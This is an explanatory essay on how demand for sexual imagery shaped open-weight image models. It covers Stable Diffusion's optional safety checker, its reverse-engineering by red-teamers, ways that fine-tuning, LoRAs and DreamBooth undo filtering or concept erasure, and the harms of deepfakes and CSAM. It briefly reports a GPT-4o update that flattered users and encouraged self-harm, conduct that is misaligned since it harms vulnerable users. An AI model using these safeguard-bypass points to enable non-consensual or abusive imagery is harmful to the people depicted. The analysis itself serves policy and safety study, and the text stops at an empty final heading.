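# How demand for sexual images has shaped open image models and the removal of their safeguards

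## Open image models, their safeguards and the kinds of sexual image at issue

Text-to-image models produce pictures from written descriptions. Some run only on the servers of the company that made them. Others are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained model, run it on a home computer, change it and share the changed version. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion as an open-weight model in August 2022. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) credits that release with making photorealistic image generation available to people who had little technical skill and no special data. Many of those people wanted illustrations or a hobby, but many also wanted sexual images, ranging from drawings of invented adults to fake nudes of real people and child sexual abuse material.

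Demand for sexual images may have influenced which models people adopt, which variants they build, where they host them and which safeguards last. Judging how strong this influence has been requires knowing what a model is and who handles it between its developer and its users.

### From noise to picture

Most open image models work by diffusion. In training, a program adds random noise to a picture and has a neural network estimate the noise. The program then adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the estimate a little better, and repeats this over a vast number of pictures and at every level of noise, from a light grain to complete static. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind Stable Diffusion, gives the quantity to minimise as the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², where ε is the noise, x_t is the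 picture after t steps of noising, and ε_θ is the network's estimate.

To generate an image, the program reverses this process, starting from pure static. The network estimates the noise in the image and the program removes some of it, repeating this for 25 to 1,000 steps. The result is a new picture of the same general kind as those in the training set.

Doing this pixel by pixel is slow and takes a lot of computing. Training the strongest earlier models took 150 to 1,000 days of computing on a single data-centre graphics chip. Rombach and colleagues therefore trained a separate network to compress a picture into a much smaller grid and rebuild it afterwards, and ran the diffusion on the small grid. If the compression shrinks each side eightfold, a 512 by 512 pixel picture becomes a 64 by 64 grid. Such savings are a large part of why ordinary people can run these models.

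The written prompt influences every step. A text encoder turns the words into lists of numbers, and layers inside the denoising network compare those numbers with each region of the unfinished picture. This comparison influences the network's estimate of what is noise and what is image. Newer open families, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, use a closely related method called flow matching, as Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) note in *Monet*, a study of eight websites that share image models. Flow matching also turns noise into a picture in stages.

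### Weights, fine-tunes and LoRAs

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them has a copy of the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert review, ranks models by how open they are, from those that outsiders cannot use at all, to those that people can use through an app or programming interface, to those whose weights anyone can download, to those whose developers also publish the training data and code. People often call downloadable models "open source", though most of their developers don't publish the training data or code.

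Releasing weights is irreversible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two text models from OpenAI. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, because the copies are on other people's machines.

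Owners of a copy can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of pictures. Full fine-tuning can change every weight and produces a complete new model as large as the old one. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, trains far fewer values. It keeps the original weights W₀ frozen and learns only a correction, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so that the adapted layer uses W₀ + BA. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method for language models, on the hypothesis that the change a model needs for a new task is simple even when the model is huge.

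A weight matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 holds 1,000,000 numbers. If the correction has rank 8, B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000, so together they hold 16,000 numbers, or 1.6 percent of the original. Their product is still a full 1,000 by 1,000 correction, but it can vary in only eight independent directions. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions would then take about 354 gigabytes, including the original model, instead of 35 terabytes.

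For image models, a LoRA is a small file that steers a base model towards a particular person, style or subject. Users can load, remove or swap LoRAs, but a LoRA is useless without a base model. It will usually not work on a base model unrelated to the one it was made for, because its factors fit that model's matrices. A base model with thousands of LoRAs may therefore be more useful than a somewhat better model with none. This helps a popular base model stay popular whatever people use it for, and makes it harder to infer from its popularity what users like about it.

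### From developer to user

Kamachee and colleagues describe how an open-weight model reaches its users. A developer trains a base model and uploads it to a model hub, a website such as Civitai or Hugging Face where people publish and download models. Modifiers download it, make fine-tunes or LoRAs, and upload the results, which other modifiers may alter again. Application builders then build websites or phone apps that run one of these variants, so that users need to supply only a photograph or a sentence. More skilled users can download models directly from the hub. Kamachee and colleagues regard developers and hubs as the bottlenecks because there are few of them compared with the many modifiers and users.

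Businesses that don't handle models also matter. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) lists eleven kinds of technology behind non-consensual sexual images, including search engines, app stores, advertising platforms and payment processors. A payment processor, for example, can refuse to process payments for a site that hosts a model's weights.

Responsibility gets harder to assign as more parties modify and redistribute a model. Casper and colleagues point out that open models often go through several rounds of this in different jurisdictions. Ding and colleagues note that several US states have made it a crime to create AI-generated intimate images but have not clearly defined which of the parties involved counts as the creator.

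### Where a safeguard can sit

A safeguard can act on the training data, the weights, the finished picture or the customer of a hosted service. OpenAI launched DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and kept it on its own servers. According to Kamachee and colleagues, the company filtered sexual images out of the training data, blocked explicit prompts and celebrity names, screened the output, and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers still got some explicit pictures out of the model, but Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used it at scale to make sexual images of particular people.

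Once a model's weights are public, the developer cannot control the safeguards on other people's copies. Moderation, meaning checks on accounts, prompts and use, continues only on the developer's own servers. A safety checker is a separate program that examines each finished picture and blocks those that look sexual, so whoever runs the model decides whether to run the checker too. Stable Diffusion was released with a checker that users could turn off.

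Changes to a model's weights are copied along with the file. Methods called "unlearning" and "concept erasure" suppress a concept, such as nudity, in a model that has already learned it. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) presents this as an alternative to output filters, which leave what the model has learned unchanged, and to retraining from scratch, which is expensive and can hurt general quality. However, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small amount of further training can often restore the suppressed capability.

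Data filtering, the removal of sexual content from training data, is the earliest safeguard and the hardest for users to undo, because they have to train the model on the missing content. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as an emerging and effective way to make non-consensual images harder to produce. However, the developer has to get it right before release, because they cannot correct copies people have already downloaded.

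It is also unclear how much a developer has to remove from the training data. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained diffusion models on pictures of blonde people and pictures of people in glasses, but none showing both. The models still produced blonde people in glasses. The child-safety concern is that a model could similarly combine what it learned from lawful adult pornography with what it learned from innocent pictures of children. Deleting only illegal images does not address that. Some child-safety guidance therefore favours removing adult material as well, which conflicts with the interests of people who want lawful sexual images of adults.

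### Lawful, non-consensual and abusive images

Lawful adult imagery covers sexual pictures of fictional adults and of real adults who consented to them. Wang and colleagues observe that some countries permit pornography while others strictly prohibit it. Platforms usually label all of it NSFW ("not safe for work"), a term that also covers quite different kinds of nudity.

Non-consensual intimate imagery, or NCII, is sexual or nude imagery of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. The same picture could be lawful if the person had agreed to it. The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) defines consent as "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization", free from force, fraud or coercion. For AI images it uses the term "digital forgery", meaning an intimate depiction of an identifiable person that a reasonable viewer could not tell from an authentic one. An obvious cartoon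 of a real person would fall outside that definition, though it might still humiliate its subject. Ding and colleagues use a broader definition that includes making the image, distributing it and threatening to do either for money. They also explain that campaigners reject the phrase "deepfake pornography" because the word "pornography" implies that the person depicted consented.

Child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, is illegal in most countries regardless of consent, which children cannot give. A fake nude of a real child is also NCII, but the law on CSAM is much stricter and applies to researchers too. Kale and colleagues describe what US law allows. With narrow exceptions, AI developers may not hold CSAM or train on it, though they can obtain hashes, short codes that identify known images. Reporting hotlines may hold it and train detectors on it, but only law enforcement may generate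 it. A developer therefore cannot lawfully check whether a new model can produce CSAM by trying to generate it, and has to test harmless stand-ins or skip the test.

Published statistics often mix these categories. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of child exploitation, counted 4,700 reports with a link to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and, according to its report *The Work Never Stops*, more than 1.5 million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports, 1.1 million, came from Amazon and, according to NCMEC, concerned suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in datasets for training AI. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society examined the 380,000 reports that Amazon filed in the first half of the year and found that all of them flagged known images of real victims and none concerned AI-generated material. In NCMEC's own breakdown,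 a little over 7,000 reports, about half of one percent of the total, involved users who had generated or possessed AI CSAM, and more than 30,000 others involved attempts to generate it. Both figures are far below 1.5 million, though they omit cases that nobody detected.

Wang and colleagues searched the eight hubs for models whose descriptions advertised something that at least one hub prohibits or restricts. They found 23,947, counting versions and copies separately. An AI classifier sorted the models into overlapping groups based on their descriptions. About three quarters offered sexual or nude content, 935 offered the likeness of a real person, which need not be sexual, and 1,105 were classified under minors in sexual contexts. Because the search targeted restricted content, these figures can't be used to estimate what share of all image models is sexual. They also don't measure how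 many images people made with the models.

Researchers sometimes have little choice but to use one category as a proxy for another. Kamachee and colleagues measured NSFW use of video models in general as a proxy for NCII, because nobody can count NCII directly. This is reasonable if the same models serve both purposes, and there is some evidence of shared tools. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common means of making AI CSAM. But different people may use the same tools for different purposes, so the number who want lawful erotic drawings can't be used to estimate how many want a fake nude of a colleague.

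### Whether demand leads or follows

Demand for sexual images may change what gets built, or it may only follow the best available model. If it only follows, people who want sexual images should mostly choose the same models as everyone else and switch when a better one comes out. If it changes what gets built, they should favour models that others do not, keep using old ones that suit them, and work on variants that would not otherwise exist.

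Kamachee and colleagues compared the sexual and other uses of ten open video models by dividing each model's share of NSFW results by its share of the rest. A ratio above 1 means disproportionate sexual use. Wan 2.x, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 2.54 in searches of Reddit forums and 1.50 in searches for model variants on Civitai and an archive of it. It scored only 1.04 among finished videos on Civitai, because it accounted for 94 percent of the sexual videos and 91 percent of the others. The Reddit ratio suggests that people interested in sexual content particularly favor Wan, while the ratio for finished videos suggests that they and other users simply use the same leading model. Search hits are a crude measure, and I would not put much weight on any one of these ratios.

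Which models count as "available" also depends on what the user wants to make. A hosted service that refuses sexual requests is not an option for someone who wants sexual images, however good its pictures are. Demand for these images could therefore push people towards open weights, even if they then chose the best open model on quality alone. Where quality and permissiveness go together, as they often do, adoption figures cannot separate their effects. The most useful evidence comes from cases where a newer model was better in general but worse at sexual images.

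## Before 2022: pornography and the adoption of new media technologies

The idea that pornography decides which media technologies succeed is decades older than open image models. In *Pornography Drives Technology*, Johnson (1996) credited pornographers with advancing movable type, photography, paperbacks, videotape, cable television, premium-rate phone lines and the Internet. The list is weak evidence because Johnson was arguing against Internet censorship and included only media that succeeded. Pornography appears on almost every new medium, so its presence on successful ones doesn't show that it helped them.

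In *Pornography, videotape and the Internet* (2000), the historian Jonathan Coopersmith argued that pornography attracts people to new technologies while prices are still high, partly because the technologies offer more privacy and easier access. As a technology matures and gets cheaper, pornography becomes a smaller part of the market, though the amount of it does not necessarily fall.

Saying that pornography "drives" a technology can mean that people who want it are among the first buyers, that their money keeps the business going, or that their demand changes the technology itself. Each claim needs its own evidence. After the Second World War, for example, American camera shops quietly rented out pornographic films for the new 8mm home projectors. American Heritage's *When Sex Drives Technological Innovation* (2025), an article on Coopersmith's research, quotes a government report on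 obscenity concluding that the films encouraged people to buy or rent projectors, screens and cameras. This is evidence of early buying, but it doesn't show that anyone built a better projector as a result.

### Home video

Adult films went on sale on videocassette in 1977, a year before ordinary Hollywood releases. According to American Heritage, they made up more than half of all recorded tapes sold over the next few years, but less than 25 percent by the mid-1980s. Their sales may still have risen, because the whole market was growing so fast. *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992), a business history of the video recorder, reports that sales and rentals of recorded tapes doubled every year from 1982 to 1986. That made the market sixteen times as large, so a product whose share halved over the same period would still have sold eight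 times as much.

Adult films made up a large share of tape sales, but at most a quarter of American video recorder owners in the late 1970s can have bought any. The other three quarters bought no recorded tapes at all, according to Cusumano and colleagues, though some may have rented or borrowed adult ones. Manufacturers advertised the machines mainly as a way to record television programmes and watch them later.

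Patchen Barss, who wrote *The Erotic Engine*, argues that this minority still kept the industry alive. Fewer than one percent of American households had a video recorder in 1979. In a passage quoted in Digital Trends' *Does porn still have the power to push new tech*, he writes that pornography consumers paid top prices for machines and tapes, which made a tiny market viable for manufacturers and rental shops. His claim is plausible for the shops, since much of what they could sell was pornography. It is less convincing for the manufacturers, who made about 2.2 million Beta and VHS machines that year, many of them for people who only wanted to record television.

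Sony launched Betamax in 1975, and the Japanese company JVC launched VHS in 1976. In the best-known version of the thesis, buyers chose VHS because Sony kept pornography off Betamax, but adult films were available on both formats. Barss found no shortage of them on Betamax, and Computerwoche quotes a speaker for the adult industry who recalled releasing films on both. The Harvard Crimson's *Costs and Benefits of the High-Def War* asserted in 2008 that no adult films existed for Betamax, having found none on sale on eBay that day. Hall (2026), in *Adult movies were not the reason Betamax really lost the video wars*, suggests that the story grew out of Sony's refusal to copy adult films on its own equipment. Independent companies could copy them, and Sony had no control over what others published on its tapes.

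The better-documented explanations are recording time and how the two companies treated their partners. Cusumano and colleagues give these figures for production and recording time.

| Year | Beta's share of Beta and VHS production | Longest Beta recording by year's end | Longest VHS recording by year's end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1975 | 100% | 1 hour | not yet on sale |
| 1976 | 61% | 1 hour | 2 hours |
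| 1977 | 56% | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| 1978 | 40% | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| 1979 | 39% | 4.5 hours | 6 hours |

Barss oversimplifies in attributing Betamax's defeat to its one-hour limit, since Sony offered two hours only five months after VHS went on sale. Betamax was hurt by falling behind again, when demand for televised sport led to longer VHS recording times. RCA, a leading American television brand, wanted a machine that could record a football game. JVC's parent company, Matsushita, put 70 engineers on the problem and doubled the VHS recording time to four hours in two months.

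Sony also handled potential allies badly. In 1975 it refused to license Betamax to Hitachi, and it was reluctant to build machines for other companies to sell under their own names. JVC did build such machines, and it let its partners help develop its format. Toshiba and Sanyo also made Betamax machines, so Hall goes too far in describing Sony as almost the only maker, but JVC recruited more companies and did it earlier. By January 1977 it had the support of Matsushita, Hitachi, Sharp and Mitsubishi, and RCA joined that spring. The main alliances were therefore forming before there was much of a market in adult tapes.

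The role of price in VHS's success is harder to judge. Hall says that competition among VHS manufacturers made their machines cheaper. Cusumano and colleagues found that basic models had similar prices and that neither format had a lasting price advantage, although Sony struggled to match the prices of the cheapest VHS machines between 1979 and 1981.

Recorded tapes reinforced VHS's lead in the 1980s. Shops stocked more VHS tapes because more customers had VHS machines, and the larger selection led new customers to buy VHS machines. By 1980 VHS already accounted for an estimated 70 to 90 percent of American tape dealers' revenue. Adult films may have contributed to this cycle, but Cusumano and colleagues think VHS would probably have won without the cycle. Their history doesn't mention pornography, which is only weak evidence against its importance, since business historians may not have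 asked about it.

Pornographers have not always backed the winning format, and backing a winner does not show that they caused its success. The Independent's *Network* says that they "unerringly picked" winning media, including VHS. In the next format war, however, many people expected HD DVD to beat Blu-ray because adult producers preferred it, according to Digital Trends, but Blu-ray won.

### Telephones, payments and streaming

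The evidence that pornography paid for a technology is stronger for telephones than for video. Commercial phone sex began in the United States in 1982, after the Federal Communications Commission ended the phone company's monopoly on recorded messages. Local opposition pushed the business to long-distance and then international numbers. American Heritage reports that by 1996 an estimated 1.5 percent of international calls were pornographic, and the business was worth $2 billion a year.

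Operators routed most of these calls through small, remote countries such as Niue and São Tomé, whose phone companies charged high rates and split the proceeds with the operators. Frederick Lane, a lawyer who wrote a book on the online sex trade, argues that this money helped small nations build the phone networks they needed to attract other businesses. The money expanded an existing technology, but there is little sign that it led to a new one. The case shows that a small share of traffic can bring in a lot of money if customers will pay enough.

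Between a third and a half of the early traffic on Minitel, the French online service that came before the web, was sexual. The proportion fell as people found other uses for the service.

Claims that pornography changed the technology itself mostly concern the Internet. American Heritage credits pornographers with some of the systems that verify online payments, and says that Playboy invested in digital watermarks to stop people using its pictures without permission. Its most concrete example is a single company, Virtual Dreams, which put half of its monthly profit of $700,000 into improving its interactive video technology.

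Digital Trends makes the bolder claim that adult sites had to adopt safer payment methods in the mid-1990s, "years before Amazon or eBay came around". Both companies opened in 1995, so the lead can't have been long, and early adoption doesn't show that adult sites invented the methods. The article also credits adult video with helping to sell fast home connections while Hollywood stayed away from the web, but gives no figures.

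Pornography may also have delayed video on demand. Digital Trends suggests that cable companies relied so heavily on pay-per-view pornography that film studios looked elsewhere for a respectable way to distribute their films, and that video on demand took off only with iTunes and Netflix. This is opinion, but Johnson's list includes only successes and so does not account for the possibility.

### Face swaps and DeepNude

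Most of this history concerns commercial pornography, but the first widely known sexual use of AI image tools was non-consensual. Cole (2017), in *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We're All F**ked*, reported on a Reddit user called "deepfakes" who put the faces of famous actresses onto the bodies of performers in pornographic videos. The user, a programmer with no expertise in machine learning, could do this with a home computer and open-source code. According to The Daily Dot, the user worked from hundreds of images of a face. Sophos notes that the results were somewhat crude, and in one video the face did not follow the head's movements properly.

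Other people quickly took up face-swapping. The Week's *AI-generated fake celebrity porn takes over Reddit* reported that the Reddit forum had more than 15,000 members soon after the first videos appeared. Vice reports that by mid-January 2018, members had built an application that ran the face-swapping program for people who could not set it up themselves.

Academic and commercial research had produced the underlying methods, but people who wanted fake pornography made them easier to use within about a month of the first press report. This is better evidence of technical change than anything in the history of home video. Kamachee and colleagues attribute the gradual spread of tools for making fake pornography partly to software from online communities devoted to synthetic sexual content.

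DeepNude, a desktop application released in 2019, was easier still to use. It turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. It did not work on men because, as Ding and colleagues explain, its training images showed only women. It had more than 95,000 active users. Its developer withdrew it soon after the first press coverage. As with a model's weights, withdrawing it could not undo the release, because people who had downloaded it kept their copies and others put rebuilt versions online.

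The most cited early count of deepfakes comes from Deeptrace's 2019 report *The State of Deepfakes*, which found 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96 percent of them pornographic. The four largest deepfake pornography websites had attracted about 134 million views, although the oldest such site dated only from February 2018. According to IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*, every pornographic video in the study showed a woman, compared with 39 percent of the non-pornographic deepfakes Deeptrace examined on YouTube. Silicon Republic reports that just four women were the targets of 684 of the videos, which had 19.1 million views in total.

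Deeptrace, the source of the 96 percent figure, had a commercial interest in the subject because it developed deepfake detection technology. Its researchers could also find videos more easily on dedicated pornography sites than in private messages or among ordinary film effects. The figure counts finished videos, so it can't be used to determine how many people made them or why anyone developed the methods. But sexual material would still make up most of the total if the count had missed several thousand harmless videos. MIT Technology Review's *The year deepfakes went mainstream* (2020) found that fake pornography still accounted for the vast majority of deepfakes three years after they first appeared. Pornography had not yet lost its majority among deepfakes, as adult films had in tape sales within a decade.

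### Why so few people made them

Making a good face swap took time and many pictures. IEEE Spectrum reports that most of the services Deeptrace surveyed needed around 250 images of the target to train the network. That many pictures would have been difficult to find for most private people, though they are easy to find for a film star. The network also had to be retrained for each new target.

DeepNude didn't require technical skill or a large collection of pictures, but it could make only one kind of alteration. Photo-editing software could produce a much wider range of fakes, but Kamachee and colleagues note that using it well took considerable time and experience.

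Tools that generated whole pictures had other limitations. Many used generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones. Training was unstable, and the first network often ended up producing only a few similar pictures. According to Kamachee and colleagues, even the most accessible text-to-image programs required extensive technical expertise and produced clearly artificial images. OpenAI's first DALL-E produced small images, and the public could not use it.

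The limits on use before 2022 therefore seem to have been technical. DeepNude's 95,000 users and the millions of views on deepfake sites suggest that many people wanted these images but couldn't or wouldn't do the work of making them. However, not every viewer would have made images even with easier tools, and some may not have wanted to choose a target themselves.

### Predictions for open image models

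If open image models follow Coopersmith's pattern, sexual images should make up a large share of their use soon after Stable Diffusion's release, then a smaller share as other users arrive, even if the number of sexual images keeps growing. The models do not fit the pattern if that share stays level or rises for years while they become cheap and common.

The history of Betamax suggests that sexual demand will not determine which base model wins. General quality, the cost of suitable hardware, licence terms and the supply of compatible LoRAs should matter more. But the comparison is seriously limited because buyers could get adult films on both kinds of tape, so the format war never tested what happens when a product excludes pornography. Data filtering comes much closer to excluding it. If an older, unfiltered model kept many of its users, that would show an influence of sexual demand that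 the format war could not.

Judging by the telephone business, people who want sexual images may provide a disproportionate share of a model hub's income. A hub that removed sexual content would then lose a larger share of its revenue than of its users. If both fell by about the same proportion, or if new mainstream customers and investors kept revenue up, video-on-demand would be the better comparison.

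The Reddit forum's application suggests that people who want sexual images will contribute to technical change mostly by making existing methods easier to use, through simpler programs and ready-made fine-tunes. If they turned out to have invented a training method that everyone else later adopted, that would be evidence of a stronger influence.

These predictions apply best to lawful adult images. The history of commercial pornography is not a useful guide to child sexual abuse material, which had no comparable open market. For non-consensual images of adults, face swaps and DeepNude are the closer precedent, and they imply that many more people will make such images once a realistic result takes only a few pictures and little skill. If the number of people making them barely changed after that, something other than technical difficulty must have been stopping people.

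## August to December 2022: Stable Diffusion's filter and the reaction to filtered training data

Stability AI announced Stable Diffusion on 10 August 2022, at first for researchers only, and published the weights twelve days later. DALL-E 2 could already make pictures of similar quality, but only on OpenAI's servers. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022), the programmer Willison called it the crucial difference that Stability AI had "released the whole thing". By the end of the year, the company had tried two safeguards against sexual images: an optional safety checker and, in November, a training set with most of the sexual images removed. Many users hated the model trained on that set.

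### The licence and the training data

Stable Diffusion was free and needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*. Its licence, *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), came from CompVis, the Munich university group that led the original project. The licence allows people to use the model commercially, modify it and share the results, but prohibits eleven kinds of use. These include breaking any law, exploiting or harming minors, harassing people, and spreading personal information that could be used to harm someone.

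The list of prohibited uses does not include sexual images of adults, so the terms allowed lawful ones. Child sexual abuse material was plainly prohibited. A fake nude of a real adult would usually have broken the clause on harassment or the one on unlawful use, but no clause mentions intimate images.

Anyone who shares a modified version must pass on the same restrictions. The licensor reserves the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", and users must make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. These terms had little force against individuals, because CompVis could not see what people did with a file on their own computers. Kamachee and colleagues consider usage terms effectively unenforceable for open-weight models. The license terms may still have deterred established companies, which are easier to identify and sue.

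Stable Diffusion's training pictures came from the web. *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* (Boykis, 2022) reports that there were 2.3 billion, selected from the collections of an organisation called LAION partly by a score for how attractive they looked. LAION's largest collection, LAION-5B, contained a substantial amount of pornography and, as researchers later found, some child abuse images. People already knew that an earlier LAION collection included pornography, and the French news site ActuIA reported that this was why Stability AI developed a safety checker.

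### How the checker scored an image

The checker relied on CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP turns a picture or a phrase into a long list of numbers called an embedding. A picture and a phrase describing it get similar embeddings. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out the checker's next steps from the published code in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*.

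The checker compared the embedding of each finished picture, v, with 17 stored embeddings, c₁ to c₁₇, each made from a word or phrase for something the developers wanted to block. It measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, (v · cᵢ) / (‖v‖ ‖cᵢ‖), which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Each concept had its own threshold. If the picture's similarity to any concept exceeded that concept's threshold, the user got a black square instead of the picture.

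The code also contained three "special care" concepts. If a picture was close to any of these, the checker lowered the thresholds for all 17 other concepts. In a made-up example, a picture that scored 0.19 against a threshold of 0.20 would normally pass, but the checker would block it if the picture was also close to a special care concept and the threshold fell to 0.18.

This procedure measures only how closely a picture resembles a concept, and it makes mistakes. Boykis got a black square when trying to generate a picture of a dolphin, presumably because the image's embedding was close to one of the 17 concepts. More importantly, the score contains no information about consent. A nude of an invented adult and a fake nude of somebody's colleague could get the same score, although one may be lawful and the other abusive.

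Rando and colleagues objected that the developers had not documented the checker and had published its 17 concepts only as embeddings, so nobody could read the list directly. All 17 turned out to concern sexual content, which left violence and gore unchecked. Companies building the model into their products could not easily tell what the checker would miss and what they needed to add. Rando and colleagues also warned that a hidden list could conceal censorship.

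The developers replied that they had hidden the words to limit users' exposure to explicit material. Rando and colleagues accepted this as a valid reason but thought the disadvantages outweighed it.

They also criticised the timing. The version for researchers had no checker until three days before the public release, so researchers, the only people with official access, used the model without one for about nine days. The weights also leaked before the public release, and ActuIA reports that users of the forum 4chan were soon making nude images with them.

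### Why the checker could not bind the user

Better documentation would have helped companies that ran the model for customers, but it would have made little difference on a home computer, where the picture is already on the user's machine when the checker runs. A check can be enforced on users only if someone else holds the picture until it passes.

In its announcement, Stability AI presented the checker as a way to remove "outputs that may not be desired by the model user", not to restrain users, and invited people to adjust it. The model card, a document describing the model and its intended uses, similarly emphasized the viewer. The passage Boykis reproduces lists "Sexual content without consent of the people who might see it" as misuse. Another entry covers impersonating people without their consent, but the card does not connect it with sexual images.

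An optional checker works reasonably well, apart from its errors, for users who want to avoid unexpected nudity. It cannot protect other people from a user who wants to make sexual images of them, because that user has no reason to leave it on.

### DALL-E 2's layers

OpenAI generated every DALL-E 2 picture on its own servers, so it could impose checks and, when someone found a gap, close it for every user. Besides the filters on training data, prompts and output described earlier, it required users to register with a verified email address and state their intended use. The technology news site The Decoder reports that OpenAI also filtered uploaded pictures, limited how many pictures users could generate at once, and had staff review questionable results.

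Several layers of checks can also make up for each other's failures. If three checks each missed one bad request in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one bad request in a thousand would get past all three. Real checks tend to fail on the same unusual cases, so the benefit is smaller. But a user who gets past one check still has to get past the rest without losing their account.

It is hard to say how much each layer contributed to DALL-E 2's good record. From August, people who wanted sexual images of a particular person could make them more easily with Stable Diffusion, and some probably never tried DALL-E 2.

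OpenAI removed sexual and violent pictures from its training data so that the model would not learn to produce them, either on request or by accident. It found that this filtering could amplify biases in the data, a side effect that Stability AI would soon encounter. According to a summary on HackerNoon, the filtered model drew more men and fewer women. Women appear more often than men in sexual images, so the filter's classifier had probably learned to associate women with sexual content and discarded too many harmless pictures of them. To compensate, OpenAI gave some of the remaining pictures more weight in training.

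### The first weeks

Two days after Stable Diffusion's public release, Reddit banned three forums for sexual images made with the model, citing its rule against non-consensual intimate media. *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Used for Non-Consensual Pornography and Misinformation* (2022), an OECD entry in a database of AI incidents, mentions fake nudes of celebrities. The forums were for sexual images in general, so the bans removed any lawful pictures of invented adults along with the fakes.

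The speed of these events fits the pattern of earlier media, in which people who wanted pornography were among the first users. It does not indicate what share of all users they made up, since a few dozen enthusiasts can fill a forum in two days.

Celebrities were the main targets at first, according to Kamachee and colleagues. In September, a method called DreamBooth let users train the model on a new face with three to five photographs. Anyone with a few pictures online then became a potential target, whether or not the original training data included them.

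One of the banned forums shared its name with Unstable Diffusion, a group that wanted image models without restrictions on sexual content. The group continued on the chat service Discord, where it presented its aim as artistic freedom. One of its moderators argued that "An artist's brush is not blocked from drawing anything" and that AI tools should not be either. Unlike a brush, these tools can turn a stranger's photograph into a realistic nude in seconds.

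### Version 2.0 and the case for removing nudity

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in late November 2022. In *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the company promised better image quality, a default size of up to 768 by 768 pixels, and new tools for enlarging pictures and for changing them while keeping their structure. It had also used a detector made by LAION to remove adult images from the training data. Rando and colleagues had recommended something similar weeks earlier, arguing that carefully selecting training data would probably prevent unsafe uses much better than any output filter.

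Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, gave child protection as the reason. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote on Discord, in a message quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. "So get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW." His argument depends on a model's ability to combine things it has only seen separately. Kale and colleagues later demonstrated this ability with blonde hair and glasses. A hosted service can at least try to block requests for the combination, but the developer of an open-weight model has to leave one of the two out of the training data.

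Unstable Diffusion instead blamed investors, saying on its fundraising page that Stability AI had "succumbed to investor pressure" and released a "heavily neutered" model. Stability AI had announced $101 million in funding since the August release, so investor pressure is possible, but Unstable Diffusion offered no evidence of it. The two explanations could both be true, since investors have their own reasons to avoid a company associated with child abuse images.

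Mostaque did not expect the change to end sexual use of the model. He pointed out that users could restore nudity by fine-tuning, and compared the new model to a pizza base to which the community would add toppings. He thought developers should start with a clean base because adding something to a trained model is much easier than removing it. This approach leaves the cost and responsibility of adding sexual content to other people. How much that deters them depends on the cost of fine-tuning, which was falling.

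### The protest

Many users were furious about Stable Diffusion 2.0. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted*, an article from the week of the release, reports that "a step back" and "a regression" were among the mildest comments on the main Stable Diffusion forum on Reddit. Some users accused the company of censorship. These complaints don't necessarily mean that users rejected 2.0 because it would no longer make pornography.

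This conclusion is uncertain because Stability AI had also replaced the text encoder, which turns the words of a prompt into numbers. It switched from OpenAI's CLIP in versions 1.x to OpenCLIP, which LAION had trained on its own public data, in version 2.0. The two encoders had learned from different pictures, so prompts that people had spent three months refining no longer gave the same results.

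The most noticeable loss was the effect of artists' names in prompts. Users had been adding the name of Greg Rutkowski, who paints fantasy scenes for games, to get dramatic pictures of wizards and dragons, but in version 2.0 his name had almost no effect. Mostaque said the company had not removed any artists. "OpenAI had loads of celebrities and artists, LAION does not," he said.

The Algorithmic Bridge claims instead that Stability AI deleted the names of famous modern artists from the picture labels. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, agrees with Mostaque and attributes the nudity change to the training data and the artist change to the encoder. Meyer relies on what Mostaque told The Verge, so this is not independent confirmation. Still, the new encoder is enough to explain why the artists' names stopped working, and the article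 that alleges deletion offers no evidence of it. On either account, the nudity filter was not the cause.

The Algorithmic Bridge also says that the missing artist names angered people more than anything else, including the missing nudity. This is one writer's impression of a forum, and people may find it easier to complain in public about artist names than about pornography. Still, it counts against the view that the anger was mainly about losing sexual images.

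### What the filter did to ordinary pictures of people

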